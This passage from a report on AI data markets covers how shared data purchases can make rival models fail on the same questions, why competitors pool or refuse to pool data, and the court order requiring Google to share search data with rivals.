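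For that reason, her remedy would probably do little. She proposes to allow exclusive deals for a limited time, say six months, after which any developer could use the text at a rate set by law. Only an exclusive deal would trigger this right, and Reddit already sells to more than one buyer, so a small developer that can't afford Reddit's ordinary price would get no help.

Peukert wants a public authority or collecting society to sell every developer a licence to copyrighted web text for a regulated fee, with larger developers paying more. This directly addresses the problem of fixed costs. He discloses that two German collecting societies, VG WORT and GEMA, represent his rights. Someone would have to choose the fee, and in the case of X and Y a tribunal could justify any fee from 6, the price under competition, to 13, the full value to the developer.

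Abbott and Marar oppose imposing such rules before harm is proven. They expect compulsory sharing to discourage companies from building the platforms that produce the data, and think existing antitrust law can deal with exclusive contracts if those contracts become a problem. American courts can already order sharing after finding a violation, as one did when it required Google to give rivals some of its search data.

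## Simulated markets in which every competitor buys more data

When every competitor buys data, all their models improve, but users can still end up with worse answers. Models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same questions, so a user who gets a wrong answer from one gains less by switching to another. The idea comes from theory and simulations published in 2022 and 2023, which used models far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that today's rival models also fail on the same questions more often than they would by chance, but nobody has shown that data purchases are the cause.

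### Two specialists become two generalists

Suppose users ask five questions about tax and five about medicine. Red answers all the tax questions correctly but only two of the medical ones, and Green does the reverse. Both then buy data in their weak field. Afterwards, both get four right in each field and miss the same two questions.

| Right answers out of ten | Before buying | After buying |
|---|---|---|
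| Each model | 7 | 8 |
| Users who choose a model at random | 7 | 8 |
| Users who always spot the right answer | 10 | 8 |

On six of the ten questions, exactly one model was right before the purchases. The purchases leave users worse off if they would have picked the right model on those six questions more than two-thirds of the time.

The loss depends on the models missing the same questions and on each model losing one right answer in its old specialty. If the models missed different questions, users who choose well would still get ten right answers. If training on purchased data only added right answers, at least as many models would answer each question correctly as before, and users couldn't be worse off.

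### Eighteen firms with a budget for labels

Kwon, Ginart and Zou (2022) simulate a market of 18 firms in *Competition over data*. Each firm starts with 50 to 200 labelled examples, which are cases whose right answer it knows. Then 10,000 users arrive one at a time, each with a case whose right answer only they know. In the paper's main illustration, the firms are car insurers and the right answer is the plan that would suit the driver best.

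Each firm has a budget of 0, 100, 200 or 400 units, and one unit buys one user's answer. A firm offers to buy when its model is unsure. The offer works like a discount coupon, and the user goes to the firm that made it, however poor its prediction. If several firms make offers, the user chooses one of them at random. If none do, the user compares all 18 predictions and picks a firm. In each case, only the chosen firm learns the right answer and trains on it.

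The number α measures how selective users are. Users are e^α times as likely to choose a firm with the right prediction as one with a wrong prediction, or about 55 times as likely at α = 4 and equally likely at α = 0. If only one of the 18 firms is right, users choose it 76% of the time at α = 4 and 30% at α = 2.

A firm with no budget for buying data learns mostly from users who chose it because it already served them well, so it becomes more specialised. Buying data breaks this feedback loop by adding data from the users the firm understands least.

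Kwon and colleagues simulated the market on seven public datasets, including insurance customers, census records, hand postures, handwritten digits and photographs. They repeated each setting 30 times and tested the finished models on new cases, without discounts.

| Measure | Dataset | No budget | 200 units | 400 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the models | Hand postures, α = 4 | 40.5% | 44.0% | 46.4% |
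| Accuracy that users receive | Insurance, α = 2 | 87.5% | 86.7% | 81.4% |
| Variety of predictions | Census records, α = 4 | 0.371 | 0.270 | 0.187 |

Variety would be 0.69 if the firms split evenly between two answers, and 0 if they all agreed. The rows come from different datasets, but the pattern was similar in most of them. The main exceptions were handwritten digits and clothing images, where users gained slightly at α = 1 and lost at α = 4. The results also held with 9 or 12 firms, when half the firms had half the budget, and when firms differed in how readily they bought data.

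If Z is the share of firms that are right about a user, the accuracy users receive is the average over all users of

Z·e^α / (Z·e^α + 1 − Z).

Suppose that on each question 9 of the 18 firms are right, and that each firm is right half the time. At α = 4, users get the right answer 98% of the time. Now suppose that all the firms are right on the same 60% of questions and wrong on the rest. The average model's accuracy has risen from 50% to 60%, but users' accuracy has fallen from 98% to 60%.

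Some of the value of variety in these simulations comes from randomness that no model could predict. Kwon and colleagues gave 30% of cases a random label. With two possible answers, about half of those labels would be wrong, so even a perfect model could match only about 85% of all labels. Insurance users received predictions that matched the label 87.5% of the time, which was possible only because some firms gave the opposite answer. Such randomness is realistic for matters of taste, where two people with the same request want different things, but not for a tax question with one right answer.

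### Better data for everyone

In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) study what happens when all competitors get better information about users at the same time. They don't model purchases, but this resembles every developer buying the same off-the-shelf data.

The example has three firms, and its numbers can be illustrated with users who want either long or short answers. The firms can't tell which users are which, but 60% want long answers and 40% want short ones. Two firms offer long answers. The third offers short ones, because that gets it 40% of the market instead of the one-third it would get by also offering long answers. Every user can find what they want, although any single firm would disappoint at least 40% of them.

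With better data, the firms can then separate users into two equal groups. In one group, 60% want short answers and 40% want long ones, so one firm still serves the minority. In the other, 80% want long answers. All three firms offer long answers there and get a third of the group each, because a firm that switched to short answers would get only the remaining 20%. Better data would cut the share of users a single firm disappoints from 40% to 30%, but with three firms it raises the share who can't find what they want anywhere from zero to 10%.

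In general, if m equally well-known firms compete and users have two possible right answers, some firm serves the minority only when the minority's share exceeds 1/m. With eight firms the threshold is 12.5%, so some firm would serve the 20% minority. Users' losses therefore jump when the minority's share drops below the threshold, then shrink towards zero as data improves further and the firms make fewer mistakes about what users want.

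Jagadeesan and colleagues found similar reversals when three to eight simulated firms sorted 50,000 photographs, using features from older image-recognition networks. With five or eight firms, users did better when the firms built on AlexNet than on the more accurate ResNet50, but with three or four firms, users did better with ResNet50.

These results assume that every firm gets the same improvement, that firms don't compete on price, and that users can mostly tell which firm is right for them. The results also depend on the number of firms and their reputations. Better data never hurts users when there are two equally well-known firms, and when one of the two was better known, it hurt users in only one of the paper's three set-ups.

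Firms that train their models to win users, rather than to be accurate on average, may deliberately offer different models. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, prove a rule for when two firms choosing between the same two models will differ. Suppose the better model is right for 80% of users and the other for 74%, including 8% whom the better one gets wrong. If both firms offer the better model, each gets 40% of users. A firm that switches to the weaker one gets the 8% to itself and half of the 66% that both models serve, or 41% in all, so it should switch. The share of users with a right answer available then rises from 80% to 88%. If the weaker model were still right for 74% of users but only 2% were served by it alone, switching would bring 38%, and both firms would offer the better model. In the paper's simulations, firms usually offered different models, and a few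 firms were enough to serve users about as well as possible.

In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) give an example, with invented quality scores, in which two platforms choose generative models from a shared pool. At first the platforms offer different models, and the average quality users get is 0.85. When a strong all-round model joins the pool, both platforms switch to it and the average falls to 0.84.

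### Do today's models fail on the same questions?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On a harder test with up to ten options and 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

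Newer tests show similar overlap in models' errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Users could still benefit from switching between models. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar gap for 15 models from nine companies. On a hard test, the best model scored 85%, and a user who always picked a correct model when there was one would have scored 97%. On an easier mix, the scores were 92.3% and 96.7%. If data purchases made all these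 models identical, such a user would lose at most the 4 to 12 points between these scores, and less if the purchases also improved the models.

Chen also tested 67 models from 21 companies on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, about two and a half times as many as expected from the overlap between pairs of models. This ratio is uncertain because 17 is a small number.

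The strongest objection to these measurements is that some questions are harder than others, so even independent respondents tend to miss the same ones. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two datasets of multiple-choice answers that Kim and colleagues had used, adjusting for how difficult or tempting each option was. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

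But this correction can also hide real similarity. If all the models share a weakness, the questions it affects look difficult. Jo and colleagues showed this with 40 near-identical models that predicted people's incomes. The models seemed unrelated until the analysis included other kinds of model. The data can't show which explanation is right for language models.

Measurements of open-ended writing have the same problem. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) finds that models express similar ideas in different words. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a 2025 claim that rival models give nearly interchangeable answers. It finds that even answers expressing different ideas have a similarity of about 0.7, because they respond to the same request. Scores of that size are therefore weak evidence of whether models have converged.

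### Does shared training data explain it?

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) is the most direct test, though it predates most current models. It reports that decision-making systems trained on the same data more reliably failed the same people. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects that depended on how each user adapted it.

For today's language models, the evidence that shared training data makes rivals' errors similar is indirect. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.94 between the error patterns of four rival models and attributes this to the web text that all four developers use. That is plausible, but the models also answered the same questions, some of which may have been harder for any model. Kim and colleagues linked agreement between models to company, architecture and accuracy, but didn't measure training data.

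Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the sameness of model output to pre-training rather than to the later stages for which developers buy most expert data. They trained a small open model on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The model still called time a river in 48% of its metaphors. When they added one example of a comparison the model already favoured, that comparison became much more common, in some cases appearing in 92% of answers.

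This suggests that purchased data mostly strengthens habits that models already share, but the effect depends on quantity. The model learned an implausible metaphor from just five to seven copies, and a purchased dataset usually contains hundreds or thousands of tasks. Fortier and colleagues also measured how much one model repeats itself, which is different from how much it resembles its rivals.

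Someone could test fairly cheaply whether buying the same data makes models more alike. They could train two open models from different companies on the same 2,000 tasks, then train fresh copies of the two models on separate sets of tasks. If it does, the first pair should fail on the same new questions more often than the second. A data vendor could run this test, but would have little reason to publish a result showing that its data makes customers' models more alike.

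### What changes for real developers

The classifiers in the 2022 simulation were so small that getting better at one kind of case could easily make them worse at another. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters has more room to add a skill without losing one, so the harm to users should be smaller, though training on new material can still damage old skills. Mercor's training of Alibaba's Qwen model raised the total number of tasks solved, but the published totals don't show whether the model stopped solving some tasks it could solve before.

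In the simulation, each of the 10,000 users gives an answer to exactly one firm, whether or not that firm pays for it. If all 18 firms spend a fixed budget of 400 units, they buy 7,200 of those answers. These purchases change which users' answers each firm gets, but not the total number of answers in the market. Tasks bought from a vendor add new material, so they should help users more than the simulation suggests. However, selling the same tasks to several developers should make their models more alike.

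Exclusive deals preserve variety, so variety should fall most among newer developers, which tend to buy shared data. A fee on purchases that harm rivals, like the one Hossain and Chen propose, might also slow convergence, while pooling data among firms would probably speed it up.

The assumption that users can often recognise the right answer matters most. In the simulation they see 18 predictions, but most people use one or two chatbots and can't easily check an answer about drug interactions. Choosing the best model is hard even for software. Chen tested four programs that chose a model for each question, and the best captured only 9% of the possible gain, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. One of the four asked GPT-5-mini to choose, and it sent every question to the same model. If users choose no better, they get roughly the average quality of the models, so data purchases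 that raise the average help them. Companies that test several models on their own work before choosing one could lose more from these purchases, as could programmers who can run the code to see whether it works.

Lower prices could offset some of the loss. Kwon and colleagues assume that every firm charges the same price, but developers with nearly identical models have little to compete on except price. In the example of Red and Green, some users might prefer eight right answers at half the price to ten at the full price.

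## Competitors that pool their data

Competing firms can also improve their models without a vendor by sharing data they already hold. Because data is non-rival, each firm keeps its own data and gains the others'. The firm with the best model may still refuse, because its competitors usually gain more from the pool than it does.

### Why a leader refuses

Suppose Red's model scores 80 and Green's scores 60, and 100 customers split in proportion to the scores. Red gets about 57 customers and Green about 43. If the two pool their data, both models score 90 and each firm gets 50 customers. Red refuses because it would lose customers despite having a better model. It would agree if better models attracted enough new customers to the market. Red breaks even if the market grows to about 114 customers, and at 120 it would get 60.

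Pooling helps firms that are behind more than firms that are ahead, because the pool can take customers from stronger firms outside it. Suppose two more firms, each scoring 100, serve the same market. Red's share is 80/340, or 23.5%, without the pool and 90/380, or 23.7%, with it. Red now gains slightly because the pool takes customers from the two stronger firms, whose combined share falls from 59% to 53%.

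Red could also insist on a pool that gives Green less. In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, Colin-Mourre and colleagues work out terms that leave the firms' relative market shares unchanged. They count sales, not just customers. A customer first picks a firm, then buys if its offer suits her, which is more likely when the firm has a better model. The table uses each score as the percentage of customers who buy.

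| Red / Green | No sharing | Full pool | Unequal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 80 / 60 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 67.5 |
| Customers | 57 / 43 | 50 / 50 | 57 / 43 |
| Sales | 45.7 / 25.7 | 45 / 45 | 51.4 / 28.9 |
| Total sales | 71.4 | 90 | 80.4 |

Under unequal sharing, Red gets all of Green's data and Green gets just enough of Red's to reach 67.5. Both then sell 12.5% more than before. Customers would prefer the full pool, because 90 of every 100 would find something that suits them, instead of 80.

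These terms don't depend on how readily customers switch, which the firms might disagree about, but they do depend on how much extra data improves accuracy. Colin-Mourre and colleagues assume that this improvement is the same for every firm. One version of the terms also gives firms no reason to understate how much data they hold. When they tested that version on data from a hotel-recommendation system, it was most profitable for hard prediction tasks and for firms that started with similar amounts of data.

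### Pools that fall apart

With three or more firms, some members can leave a pool and form a smaller one. In *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, Tang, Chaudhury and colleagues study which arrangements remain stable when firms can do this. They write an arrangement as a matrix, a table showing the fraction of each firm's data that every other firm receives. Here Red and Green share all their data with each other, and a third firm, Blue, is left out.

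| Receiver | Red's data | Green's data | Blue's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Green | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An arrangement is in the core, and therefore stable, if no group of firms could leave it, share data only among themselves, and each win more customers. The number of customers they would win depends on how the other firms respond. Tang and colleagues assume that the group expects the most harmful response, in which all the outsiders share all their data with one another.

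Suppose the three firms have equally useful data, and a firm's score is the number of datasets it holds. If Red and Green pool their data and every customer goes to the best model, Red and Green each score 2 and take half the market, while Blue scores 1 and gets no customers. Blue can't break up the pair. If it offers Red a full swap, they would tie at 2 and Red would still have only half the market. If Blue accepts less than a full swap, its score stays below Red's and it still gets no customers, so it has no reason to make the offer.

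A three-way pool would give each firm only a third of the market, so any two members would leave it. With five equal firms, three would pool their data and shut out the other two. Tang and colleagues prove that some stable arrangement always exists when all customers choose the best model, however the firms' data and methods differ. To prove this, they consider groups whose members could all reach the same score and that outsiders couldn't beat. They choose the group with the largest market share per member, breaking ties in favor of the one with the most members. Sometimes the group is a single firm with so much data that it shares none.

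So stability is not much comfort to users. In the five-firm example, the best models learn from only three of the five datasets.

Now suppose that customers respond gradually, splitting in proportion to the scores. Red and Green get 40% each and Blue gets 20%. Blue offers Red all its data in return for half of Red's. If Red accepts and stops sharing with Green, Red scores 2, Blue 1.5 and Green 1. Red's share rises to 44% and Blue's to 33%, while Green's falls to 22%. Green then has good reason to make its own offer. A three-way pool wouldn't stop these offers, because any two members could leave together and get 40% each instead of 33%.

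Tang and colleagues prove that no arrangement is stable in a market like this with three or more equal firms. A firm that is slightly behind still gets some customers, so it will accept a lopsided deal that would be worthless to it in a winner-take-all market. The proof of stability in winner-take-all markets depends on the assumption about how outsiders respond, but this result doesn't, because a group that expected a milder response would be even more willing to leave.

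The more a breakaway group could gain by leaving, the less stable the full pool is. With a great many equal firms and customers who respond in proportion to a firm's score, the most profitable breakaway group has about 71% of the members, and each gets about 21% more customers. If customers respond to the square of the score, the gain is 33%. Tang and colleagues show that no other arrangement leaves a breakaway group less to gain. A contract that made leaving cost a member more than a fifth of its revenue could therefore hold the pool together in the proportional case.

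Requiring any group that shares data to divide its revenue equally also restores stability. After Blue's lopsided offer, Red and Blue would have 78% of the market between them, or 39% each. Red already has 40%, so it turns the offer down.

Tang and colleagues also tested how easily firms could find a stable arrangement when all customers choose the best model. They divided 20,640 California housing records among 12 simulated firms. Some firms held incomes and house ages, some held room and population figures, and some held locations. Predicting prices well required all three kinds of data. Their "peeling" method starts with every firm in the pool and repeatedly drops the least accurate one, as long as the remaining group can still beat the outsiders.

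The shortcut method found a stable arrangement in all 30 trials based on the housing data and in 89% of 200 trials with random numbers, although one existed in every trial. It took under 0.015 seconds even with 30 firms. The customers in these trials were also simulated, so the trials are evidence that the calculation is easy, but not that real firms would reach the same agreement.

### Competing on price or on quantity

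A fixed market share is a crude measure of what a firm gains, because a firm with lower costs can also change its price or expand. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, include these responses. Their example is two taxi companies that use trip records to schedule drivers. More records mean less time in traffic, and each company's cost per kilometre is

a + b / n^β,

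where n is the number of records, a is the cost with a perfect model, and β is lower when the task is harder to learn. A number γ measures how similar the two services are. It is 0 if customers never treat one as a substitute for the other, and close to 1 if the two are nearly identical.

The company with more data gains from a full pool when

(2 − γ) × (what pooling saves it) > γ × (its present cost advantage).

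Both costs are per kilometre. This result applies under Cournot competition, where the companies choose how many kilometres to offer and the price adjusts. Under Bertrand competition, where they set prices and serve all the resulting demand, the first factor drops to 2 − γ − γ².

Suppose the larger company has 60 units of data and the smaller one has 40, with γ = 0.8 and β = 1. Pooling lowers the larger company's cost by 1/60 − 1/100 = 0.0067, and its cost advantage before pooling is 1/40 − 1/60 = 0.0083 (both multiplied by b). If the companies compete on quantity, the left side of the inequality is 0.0080 and the right side is 0.0067, so the larger company shares its data. If they compete on price, the left side falls to 0.0037 and the larger company does not share. Companies that compete on price pass more of the savings on to customers, so they gain little from a cost reduction that their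 competitor also gets.

The rule also gives the smallest share of the combined data that the smaller company must hold before the larger one will agree.

| | Competing on quantity | Competing on price |
|---|---|---|
| Similar services (γ = 0.8), easier task (β = 1) | 39% | 43% |
| Similar services (γ = 0.8), harder task (β = 0.5) | 37% | 42% |
| Less similar services (γ = 0.4), easier task (β = 1) | 31% | 32% |

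The similarity of the services matters most in these examples. The difficulty of the task matters much less, though Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that its effect is always in the direction shown. The smaller company gains from a full pool in every case.

If the companies can share part of their data, they bargain over how much each gives instead of just accepting or refusing. Under quantity competition, the smaller company gives all its data and the larger one gives a fraction in return. With the 60–40 split and γ = 0.8, the larger company gives about 42% of its data. With an 80–20 split, it gives about 2%, or 1.6 units in exchange for 20. These figures are approximations that hold when the savings from machine learning are small compared with the profit margin.

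AI developers publish prices, which resembles Bertrand competition. But chip shortages limit how many users they can serve, and a firm that has already committed to its capacity behaves more like a Cournot competitor. Developers are probably somewhere in between, and their products are similar enough that larger developers would usually refuse to pool all their data with a much smaller one.

### Competitors that send false data

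A firm that agrees to share can still cheat. Many proposed pools use federated learning, in which each firm trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server averages the changes and returns the improved model. The data never leaves its owner, so nobody else can check it.

*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) starts with a simple case. Suppose ten taxi companies each send a server their average journey time to the airport, and the server returns the average of the ten. If one company adds a random error to its figure, it can remove its effect from the result because it knows what it added, but the other nine can't. If the company cares about being more accurate than its competitors, it gains from the lie without making its own estimate worse.

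Each company always gains by lying more, so there is no stable outcome in which lying is limited. A company could defend itself by relying more on its own figure, but as long as it gives the shared average any weight, the others gain by distorting that average further.

The proposed remedy is a fine proportional to the squared distance between a company's figure and the average, with the money going to the other companies. Suppose one of the ten adds an error whose average square is 100. This raises each competitor's squared error by 100/10² = 1, which is what the liar gains. Its fine, after subtracting the increase in what it gets back from the others' fines, rises by 80C, where C is the rate of the fine. Lying stops paying when C is above 1/80. For N companies, the rate must exceed

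1 / ((N − 1)² − 1).

On average, an honest company receives as much as it pays in fines. A company will want to join if it puts enough weight on its own accuracy relative to its competitors' errors. In a pool of ten companies, the first weight must be at least about one eighth of the second, and in a pool of three, at least three quarters. Larger pools are easier to keep honest because each member's lie has less effect on the pool.

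Dorner and colleagues also designed a version without money, in which the server returns a less accurate average to companies whose figures look suspicious. They later found a mistake while using a language model to check the paper's proofs formally. They had overlooked that a company ignoring the server's answer would lose nothing by sending wildly inaccurate figures. The corrected version works only if every company commits to giving the shared average at least some weight.

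A simulation trained real models on handwritten characters and on tweets through federated learning, with three participants chosen at random in each of 10,650 rounds. One third of the participants could add noise to their updates. Without a fine, they benefited from doing so. With a large enough fine, their best amount of noise was close to zero, and honest participants mostly paid very little. The simulation tested only random noise, but a competitor might do something subtler, such as sending updates that make the model slightly worse at one profitable task.

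The fine also falls on honest members whose data is unusual. If nine companies serve a city and the tenth serves its mountain suburbs, the tenth's figures will always be far from the average, although its data may be the most useful to the pool.

### Pools run by drug companies

Drug companies have built such pools. In MELLODY, a three-year project, ten of them worked with universities and technology firms to train models that predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. The project had €18 million from the European Union and the participating companies, according to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022). *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review article, puts the combined data at more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million compounds. The companies kept their measurements and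 sent model updates instead.

All ten companies improved their models, but only modestly. On one measure, pooling closed 4% of the gap between a typical model and a perfect one, which would raise a score of 0.70 to about 0.71, and on another it closed 2%. A third measure, which reflects how many molecules a model can make confident predictions about, rose by a median of 12%. The project's own paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), also reports gains for each company.

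A more recent pool had larger gains. In 2025 Apheris, a company that sells federated-learning software, organised five drug companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) to improve OpenFold3, a public model that predicts the shapes of proteins and of the drug molecules bound to them. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* covered the partnership when it began. Together the five had 20,167 private structures, which roughly tripled the drug-relevant data available for training, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*.

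Each company used 16 of the pool's 80 processors for nearly a month. The companies waited for the slowest one to finish each training round, so that faster members wouldn't have more influence on the model. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* also describes how the companies agreed on a common format and checked their own data against it, because no one could inspect all the data centrally. These precautions catch mistakes but would do less against a member that deliberately spoiled its updates.

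Apheris tested the pooled model on 1,056 structures outside its training data. The share with the drug molecule in the right position rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, and the share with an accurate prediction of where the molecule and protein touch rose from 35.6% to 52.1%. The pooled model also beat every model trained on one company's data alone. That comparison matters most to a firm deciding whether to join, because it could train on its own data instead. Apheris has a commercial interest in these results, but the members have acted on them. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have joined AstraZeneca in a second project, which predicts how strongly a drug binds to its target.

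Neither pool measured whether any member lost sales to another. The risk of lost sales is probably small, because drug companies sell drugs and use the models only to find them. Two companies with the same model can work on different diseases, which corresponds to a low γ in Tsoy and Konstantinov's formula. Each member of the second pool contributed several thousand structures, so none gave up a large lead. AI developers sell the model itself, often to the same customers, and a developer with a lead would give up much more by pooling its data.

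A pool can also have one firm at its centre. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes TuneLab, through which the drug company Eli Lilly lets others use its models and in return trains them on the users' data. Lilly learns from every participant, so the arrangement looks more like the unequal bargain between a large taxi company and a small one than a pool of equals.

### Why competition authorities care

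A firm such as Lilly can usually decide alone who gets its data, unless a court orders it to share, as with Google's search data. Agreements between competitors get more scrutiny. American and European law both prohibit agreements that restrict competition, but allow joint projects whose benefits outweigh the harm. Members of a data pool can make a good argument for it if it gives users a better model than any of them could build alone.

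The argument is weaker if the pool shuts competitors out, as the stable pools in winner-take-all markets do. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against a news cooperative whose members shared their reporting and could block a local competitor from joining. In 2022 the European Commission obtained binding promises of fair access from Insurance Ireland, a trade association that runs a database of insurance claims. The Commission was concerned that the association had delayed or refused access to some insurers trying to enter the Irish motor-insurance market. A pool of the three largest developers that excluded everyone else would worry the authorities much more than a pool of three small developers that excluded OpenAI.

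Pooling can also reveal each member's plans. In 1921 the Supreme Court ruled against hardwood producers that circulated detailed reports of one another's prices, stocks and expectations. Four years later it allowed flooring manufacturers to exchange average costs and past sales without naming customers. Federated learning resembles the flooring case, because members see only combined model updates. If developers swapped training tasks, their pool would be closer to the hardwood case, because a developer's tasks show what it plans to sell next.

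Sharing revenue stabilises a pool in theory, but it is also the part of the arrangement most likely to violate antitrust law. If Red and Blue divide their combined revenue equally, each keeps only half of what it earns by winning a customer from outside and gains nothing by winning one from the other. In *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court condemned an arrangement in which two Tucson newspapers set prices jointly and pooled their profits. Congress created an exemption for struggling newspapers the next year, but AI developers have no similar exemption.

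Sharing can also discourage firms from buying new data. In the mild case of Red and Green, a firm earned 17 if it alone had a dataset, each earned 12 if both had it, and each earned 10 if neither did. If the dataset cost 5, Red would buy it for itself and gain 2 after paying for it. If a pool's rules required Red to share it with Green, Red would gain only 2 before paying for it, and would not buy.

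An agreement to withhold data can also break the law. If Red and Green agreed to boycott a vendor, they would be acting as a buyers' cartel, and users would go without a better model. The same goes for developers that agree never to sell their data to a newcomer. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for engineers' agreement not to bid against one another on price, so an agreement not to supply virology tasks to firms with poor security might also be illegal. Developers with a real safety reason would be better off asking the government for a rule than making a private agreement.

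## The court order that Google share search data with rivals

A court can force a market leader to share data that it would never pool voluntarily. In September 2025 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google must give competing search engines and AI developers some of the data behind its search engine, for little more than the cost of copying it. Both sides have appealed, and by early December 2026 no rival was publicly known to have received the most valuable part, the records of what people search for and click on. The best measurements suggest that those records would help a small newcomer noticeably but an established rival such as Microsoft's Bing only slightly.

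### How Google came to owe its rivals data

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising through contracts that made it the default search engine in browsers and on phones.

Google's purchase of default positions affected rivals much as a purchase of data would have. The contracts brought Google far more queries than any competitor received, and it used them to improve its results. Better results attracted more users, who supplied more queries. Mehta considered this lead in data a gain from the illegal contracts and thought an antitrust remedy should take it away.

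The judge refused the enforcers' more drastic requests, including a forced sale of the Chrome browser and a ban on all payments for default positions. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* summarises his worry that a payment ban would hurt the browser and phone makers that receive the money, and might raise phone prices. He also declined to make Google share its advertising data, because the enforcers had not shown how that would increase competition.

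### What Google must hand over

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Judge Mehta signed on 5 December, requires Google to provide approved rivals with two kinds of data and, temporarily, finished search results.

| | Index data | User data | Live search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A list of the web pages Google has indexed, with a few facts about each | Records of US users' searches and behaviour that feed two Google models | Google's ranked results for a rival's own queries |
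| Price | Marginal cost | Marginal cost | No worse than any other customer gets |
| Amount | The whole web index | At least two releases | Up to 40% of the rival's US queries in the first year, then falling |

For each page in its index, Google must supply an identification number, the address, any duplicate pages, the dates Google first saw and last visited the page, a spam score and a flag for the type of device. The data doesn't include the pages' contents, so a rival learns which pages exist and which to skip but still has to fetch them itself. If a forum such as Reddit blocks the rival's crawler, a list of Reddit addresses won't help much.

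The user data is harder to get from other sources. Suppose somebody types "adult tooth loose one side", ignores the first four results and stays on the fifth. A search engine with enough records of this behavior can move the fifth result up. Google must share the records of this kind that it uses for Glue, a statistical model built on a huge log of queries and clicks, and for RankEmbed, a model that helps rank pages. It does not have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or finished language models.

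Marginal cost is the extra cost of producing one more copy, so a price set at that level does not help cover the cost of running a search engine. Under this rule, the ordinary licence that cost $5 million in the fierce case of Red and Green would be almost free.

Mehta did not extend marginal-cost pricing to the live results because he thought very low prices from Google would harm companies that already sell search results and discourage others from entering that business. The live results are meant to support rivals while they build their own search engines, so the permitted share falls over five years.

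### Which AI developers qualify

The judgment defines a competitor as any company that offers, or might soon offer, a general search engine, search text ads or a generative AI product in the United States. Google wanted AI products left out because they had played no part in the original violation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the judgment, explains that chatbots had become a serious threat to search engines by the time of the remedies trial, and that Google must not extend its dominance to chatbots.

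Only products that answer questions on a wide range of topics count, so a chatbot such as ChatGPT is covered but a photo-editing tool isn't. A developer must also meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in, or with, search or search advertising. The national security test probably excludes most Chinese developers. Approval lasts a year, and Mehta named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should have no trouble renewing it.

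The parties argued most about what a rival may do with the data. Google (2025) told the court that letting rivals sell or share it would defeat the purpose of the remedy and endanger users' privacy. The enforcers replied that a small search engine might need to share it with an AI company in a joint venture. Judge Mehta banned both but allowed a rival to ask the court or its technical committee for an exception.

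Rivals may use the data to answer individual queries and to improve their algorithms and products. They may also sell their own search results to others, even if Google's data helped to produce them, so some of the benefit could reach firms that never qualify. Judge Mehta rejected a clause that would have limited the data to serving users in the United States, because many rivals serve the whole world from one system. But he agreed with Google that rivals should not train language models on the live results.

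### The technical committee and the appeals

A committee of five experts, paid by Google, helps the enforcers supervise the order. The federal government, the states and Google each chose one member, and those three were to choose the other two. The members may inspect Google's source code. They also advise on the hardest question, how to disguise the user data so that nobody can trace a search to a person.

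Google has up to six months to build the system after the enforcers settle the privacy rules. If they settled the rules in December 2026, the first release could come as late as June 2027. The judgment took effect in early February 2026 and lasts six years, so rivals would have the data for less than five years of that term. Google has complained to the district court that the enforcers' proposals go beyond what Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

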